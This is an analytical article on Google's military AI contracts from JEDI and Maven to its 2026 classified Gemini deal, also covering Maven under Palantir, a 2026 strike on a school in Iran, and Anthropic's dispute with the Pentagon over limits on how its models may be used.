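JEDI raised a different problem from Maven. The Pentagon mainly wanted storage and computing, which the principles hardly cover. But the contract could run for ten years and would support military systems not yet built, and the winner might have little control over how the military used its technology. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said JEDI would "revolutionize how we fight and win wars". Google could not have vetted a decade of such work in advance, so it was fair to say that it "couldn't be assured" the work would follow its principles. Google did not make the much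 stronger claim that JEDI broke them. Fortune noted that some critics asked why the principles kept Google from bidding on JEDI but not from developing Dragonfly, a search engine designed to comply with Chinese censorship.

The complaint about a single supplier was partly about principles. With several suppliers, Google could have taken the work it was comfortable with and left the rest to Amazon or Microsoft. A sole supplier could not have chosen this way, and Black said this could put Google in a tough situation. The complaint also had a commercial motive. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle had all criticised the single award, which they thought favoured Amazon, but industry sources still expected all three to bid.

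Google's missing certifications were a real obstacle. It lacked Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that hold secret data, which only Amazon seems to have had. It also had only "moderate" approval under FedRAMP, the government's general security standard for cloud services, while Amazon and Microsoft had "high". But Defense One reported that the Pentagon's draft terms gave the winner nine months to obtain the certification it needed. Microsoft stayed in the competition with Level 5. Google could have bid and promised to obtain the missing certifications if it had been willing to build what they required.

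Nine Google engineers refused to build the air gap, a critical component of the separate government clouds that Amazon and Microsoft had used to earn their higher approvals. If Urs Hölzle postponed the feature because of their objections, Google's lack of certification resulted partly from the protest. But Bloomberg's reporters were told that the feature was not very difficult technically, and Google could easily have found other people to build it. Alfred Rivera, a former official at the Pentagon's information-technology agency, told Federal News Network that Google had been reluctant even to consider infrastructure separate from its existing cloud, and that such a system did not seem to fit the way it delivered its services. The engineers may have slowed Google down, but their refusal does not explain why its rivals already had government clouds and it did not.

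Google would probably have lost the JEDI bid anyway. Bergen reported in June that the company had been a long shot even before the protest, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies prefer. Pentagon officials and suppliers widely saw Amazon as the front-runner, according to Gadgets 360, and procurement specialists quoted in CRN's *Google Withdraws From JEDI Bidding, Criticizes Military Decision For Single Cloud Vendor* said that only Amazon met all the requirements. Google therefore gave up little by withdrawing, and its principles made a better public reason than likely defeat. Black came close to saying so when she said the decision made sense given "where we are in the market" as well as Google's principles.

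The Tech Workers Coalition, which campaigns for employees to have a say in technology companies' decisions, credited "sustained" pressure from workers for Google's withdrawal, according to Bloomberg's *Google drops out of Pentagon's US$10 billion cloud competition*. The pressure mattered because a bid would have meant another fight with employees over a contract that Google was unlikely to win. But the commercial obstacles were probably enough by themselves to keep Google out. Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021) reported that when the Pentagon replaced JEDI with JWCC, a contract open to several suppliers, Google asked to compete for it with the same principles still in force.

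## Defence criticism of the withdrawal and Google's return to military work

On 26 June 2018, less than four weeks after Greene announced that Google would not seek a follow-on contract, Robert Work attacked the decision at a conference in Washington. Work, who had created Maven before leaving the Pentagon in July 2017, had recently joined an advisory board at Govini, a data company. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon had considered Maven "the absolutely least objectionable thing" it could ask of Google. Over the next nine months, a senator, the country's top general and the president also criticised Google, mostly over its business in China.

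### Lives and adversaries

Work argued mainly that Maven could save lives. Analysts reviewed only 15 per cent of the video from one airborne camera system, Gorgon Stare, and software that searched the rest might reveal an attack in preparation or prevent a strike on the wrong people. Work was more candid than Google had been in accepting the protesters' premise that the software "might end up with us taking a shot". But he thought it might also save "500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians".

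The number was illustrative. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher who spoke later at the same conference, replied that counting lives saved hides a technology's indirect effects, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). She added that helping the American defence industry might also help other countries.

Work's argument is also stronger as a defence of Maven than as a criticism of Google for leaving it. Google finished the contract and other suppliers continued the work, so its departure would have led to more deaths only if those suppliers' software was worse or arrived later, which none of the critics showed.

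Josh Marcuse, who directed the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, argued that adversaries would use AI and said he did not want to arrive at "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". The academics who backed the protest had proposed a treaty against autonomous weapons, which would restrain adversaries that signed and obeyed it. But the treaty would not cover software that labels objects in video, so it did not address his argument as it applied to Maven. Opponents of Maven had to accept some military disadvantage or hope that another company would do the work.

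### Google in China

Google had recently opened an AI research centre in Beijing. Work said that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center", because China's policy of civil-military fusion requires companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. He added that he had not heard the Maven protesters complain about the centre.

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 14 March 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that at least indirectly helped the Chinese government. In the transcript Hawley's office published in *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, said he had not heard the word "refuse" but saw "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". General Joseph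 Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called the benefit to China's military indirect and then "more of a direct benefit". President Trump soon tweeted that Google was helping China's military but not America's.

Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare. Dunford rejected this response a week later. He said that companies in China generally had to host a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property would reach the military, according to Defense One's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019). He added that his warning applied to every technology company.

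Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, gave a more careful assessment in IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. She knew of no definitive public evidence that Google's work had directly helped the Chinese military, but she thought the risk was real because Google's current and potential partners included Fudan and Tsinghua universities, which took part in the fusion policy. Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also had research centres in China.

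The charge of hypocrisy was therefore partly fair, but the critics applied it selectively, and it was irrelevant to whether Google should have helped to analyse drone video. Work's remark about the protesters soon became outdated when Google employees criticised the company's plans for a censored Chinese search engine.

Sundar Pichai met Trump and Dunford on 27 March. Dunford repeated his concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump says Google is committed to US not Chinese military*. Trump announced that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military".

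### Shanahan and Walker in 2019

Jack Shanahan, the general who had directed Maven, was much less hostile. In November 2019 he shared a stage with Google's Kent Walker at an event that Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019) called an "unlikely lovefest". He said the Pentagon had received "products that we were very pleased with", and he regretted that some of the engineers had felt ostracised by their colleagues.

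Shanahan complained that Google had made "a strategic decision" not to talk about Maven and that people had then imagined the worst, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). This fits the contract's terms on publicity. But the Pentagon was also secretive, withholding all 5,000 pages of its records on Google's work. Shanahan also insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project", but FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven* pointed out that Maven's official name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, suggested otherwise.

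Walker said that Google had pressed "the reset button" until it had AI principles and a review process, and that the decision concerned "a discrete contract". The dates do not support him, because Google had its principles nine months before the contract expired and could have resumed talks about Maven. Instead, it said it would not have bid for the contract under those principles. Walker was right, however, that Google had never given up defence work, and he said it was "eager to do more", though not on weapons.

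### Greene's departure

Greene had left by then. On 16 November 2018 she announced that Thomas Kurian, formerly head of products at Oracle, would replace her. GeekWire quoted her as writing that she had told her family and friends "it would be for two years" when she took the job in December 2015, but she had stayed for three. *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down* (Vanian, 2018) reports that she now wanted to mentor and invest in women with engineering or science backgrounds who ran companies.

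The press offered other explanations. ITPro's *A retrospective on Diane Greene's tenure as Google Cloud CEO* cites unnamed sources who said that Pichai sympathised with the Maven protesters while Greene resisted calls to end the relationship with the Pentagon. The sources also reported disagreements over acquisitions and over her sales staff, who annoyed the advertising and maps departments by trying to bundle their products with cloud services. Current Analysis' *CEO Diane Greene Prepares to Exit Google* (2018) mentions a missed chance to buy Red Hat, a software company that IBM was buying for $34 billion.

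Greene may well have planned to stay for only two years, but that does not explain why she left when she did. Maven was probably one cause among several. According to ITPro, Google Cloud still ran only about 3 per cent of business applications in the cloud, compared with 41.5 per cent for Amazon and 29.4 per cent for Microsoft. This low share would have worried Google more than one small contract, although Dave (2018) noted in *Google Cloud names Thomas Kurian to replace CEO Diane Greene* that the ban on weapons work had also reduced the division's number of potential customers.

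Greene handed over to Kurian in January 2019 but stayed on Alphabet's board. On 30 April, Alphabet (2019) announced, without giving a reason, that she would not seek re-election when her term ended on 19 June.

Greene has since said little in public about Maven. In a later interview about her career, she described the purpose of Google's AI as finding mines and responding to disasters. She added that, according to the Pentagon, the headlines bore "the hallmarks of foreign interference from state actors". Google's work plan described a tool with much broader uses than finding mines. The petition, the resignations and the leaked emails all came from inside Google, though foreign governments may have amplified the story.

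### Google's way back

Kurian openly argued for Pentagon work. At a staff meeting in November 2021, more than 1,000 employees backed a question about why Google was pursuing JWCC after declining its predecessor, JEDI. Kurian answered that Google would be "proud to work with the DoD" and could do so in many areas with "no conflict to Google's AI principles", according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for JWCC orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

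In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that broke international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supported national security. Marcuse had made much the same argument to Google in 2018.

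That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Google's contract could be worth more than 13 times the $15 million its sales staff had expected from Maven. The company still turned down some military work, including the drone-swarm contest.

### Maven without Google

Maven grew far beyond drone video after Google left. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became its main supplier and built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone footage with satellite and radar images, intercepted communications and other data. The display marks possible targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and protected sites with blue ones. An officer can approve a target and send the decision directly to a weapon. The system is close to the "Google Earth for war" that Colonel Cukor had wanted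 from Google.

The Pentagon credited Maven with helping to find targets for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029. Image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to about 1,000, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raised it to about 5,000. One of these models, Anthropic's Claude, had been in the system and on classified networks since July 2025, according to GZERO Media (2026).

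The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

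The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Old intelligence could have caused the strike even if the software had no fault, but officers with 1,000 targets to strike in a day have less time to notice that a record is old. Work had hoped in 2018 that Maven would prevent strikes on the wrong people, and the Minab strike is evidence that it did not do so reliably.

### Anthropic's refusal and Google's deal

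By the time the war began, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. It gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree, and threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", a label normally applied to foreign adversaries.

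Jack Shanahan sided with Anthropic, writing, "I'm sympathetic to Anthropic's position, more so than I was to Google's in 2018" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). He considered the company's limits reasonable and thought language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* argued the opposite, comparing Anthropic to an aircraft maker, which tells the military at what point a jet becomes unreliable but does not demand a promise that no pilot will go past it. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance did not depend on whether Claude was good at it.

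Anthropic refused. The Pentagon applied the label and told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and an injunction temporarily preserved its eligibility for defence contracts, according to PixelMind AI. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), their organisers said Google had proposed wording to prevent domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without proper human control. The organisers doubted that anyone could enforce this wording on a classified network, where Google could not see what the military was doing.

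News of the signed deal came within about a day. The deal allowed use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Urwin (2026) in *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the terms say Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told her that this does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a lawful use, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said it must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Greene had written in 2018 that Google could not control every use of its technology, and under this contract it agreed not to block lawful government uses.

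### Why the second protest failed

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 by June, nearly 5,000 eventually | More than 600 on 27 April, about 1,000 by early May |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | Just under 5 per cent | About half of one per cent |
| What Google supplied | Image-recognition software for one programme | General-purpose models for classified networks |
| Limits on use | Public assurances that the work was "non-offensive" | Any lawful use, with no veto for Google |
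| Outcome | No follow-on contract | Google signed and defended the deal |

Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. This probably kept some people from signing in 2026. But Google had already gone ahead with its JWCC bid in 2021, before its largest layoffs, even though 1,000 employees wanted an explanation. Some of them may not have opposed the bid, and JWCC was less alarming than the 2026 deal. Even so, Google's leaders were resisting pressure over military work while the company was still hiring heavily.

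She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. News of the contract had spread through these channels in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that in 2026 some colleagues did not know about the letter or even the deal. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who resigned in June over the company's military ties, wrote that none of this was "being debated or communicated within the company", according to Business Today (2026). Restricting internal communication explains the small number of signatures well, but not why Google ignored the people who did sign, who included senior people and members of the laboratory that builds Gemini.

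Competitors' deals made Google's decision easier to defend, since Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms by early May. But competitors had been willing to do such work in 2018 too, as managers reminded employees at the time. OpenAI's experience suggests that protest could still have some effect. After staff dissent, a customer boycott and a resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

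The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic changed the consequences of refusal much more. When Google dropped Maven, it gave up a small contract and took some abuse from generals and politicians. If it had refused in 2026, it might have been given the same label as Anthropic, which would have put its large cloud business with the government and its contractors at risk. Anthropic's removal also left a gap in the market that Google wanted to fill. Fear of the label cannot explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the dispute. It also does not fully explain the terms Google accepted, because Bullock thought OpenAI had obtained a firmer guarantee against some domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

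The protesters' timing was also worse in 2026. In 2018 they had months to organise against an expiring contract, and Google could satisfy them by not renewing it. This time they delivered their letter about a day before the deal became public, and Google would have had to turn down a contract that its leaders had spent years preparing to win.
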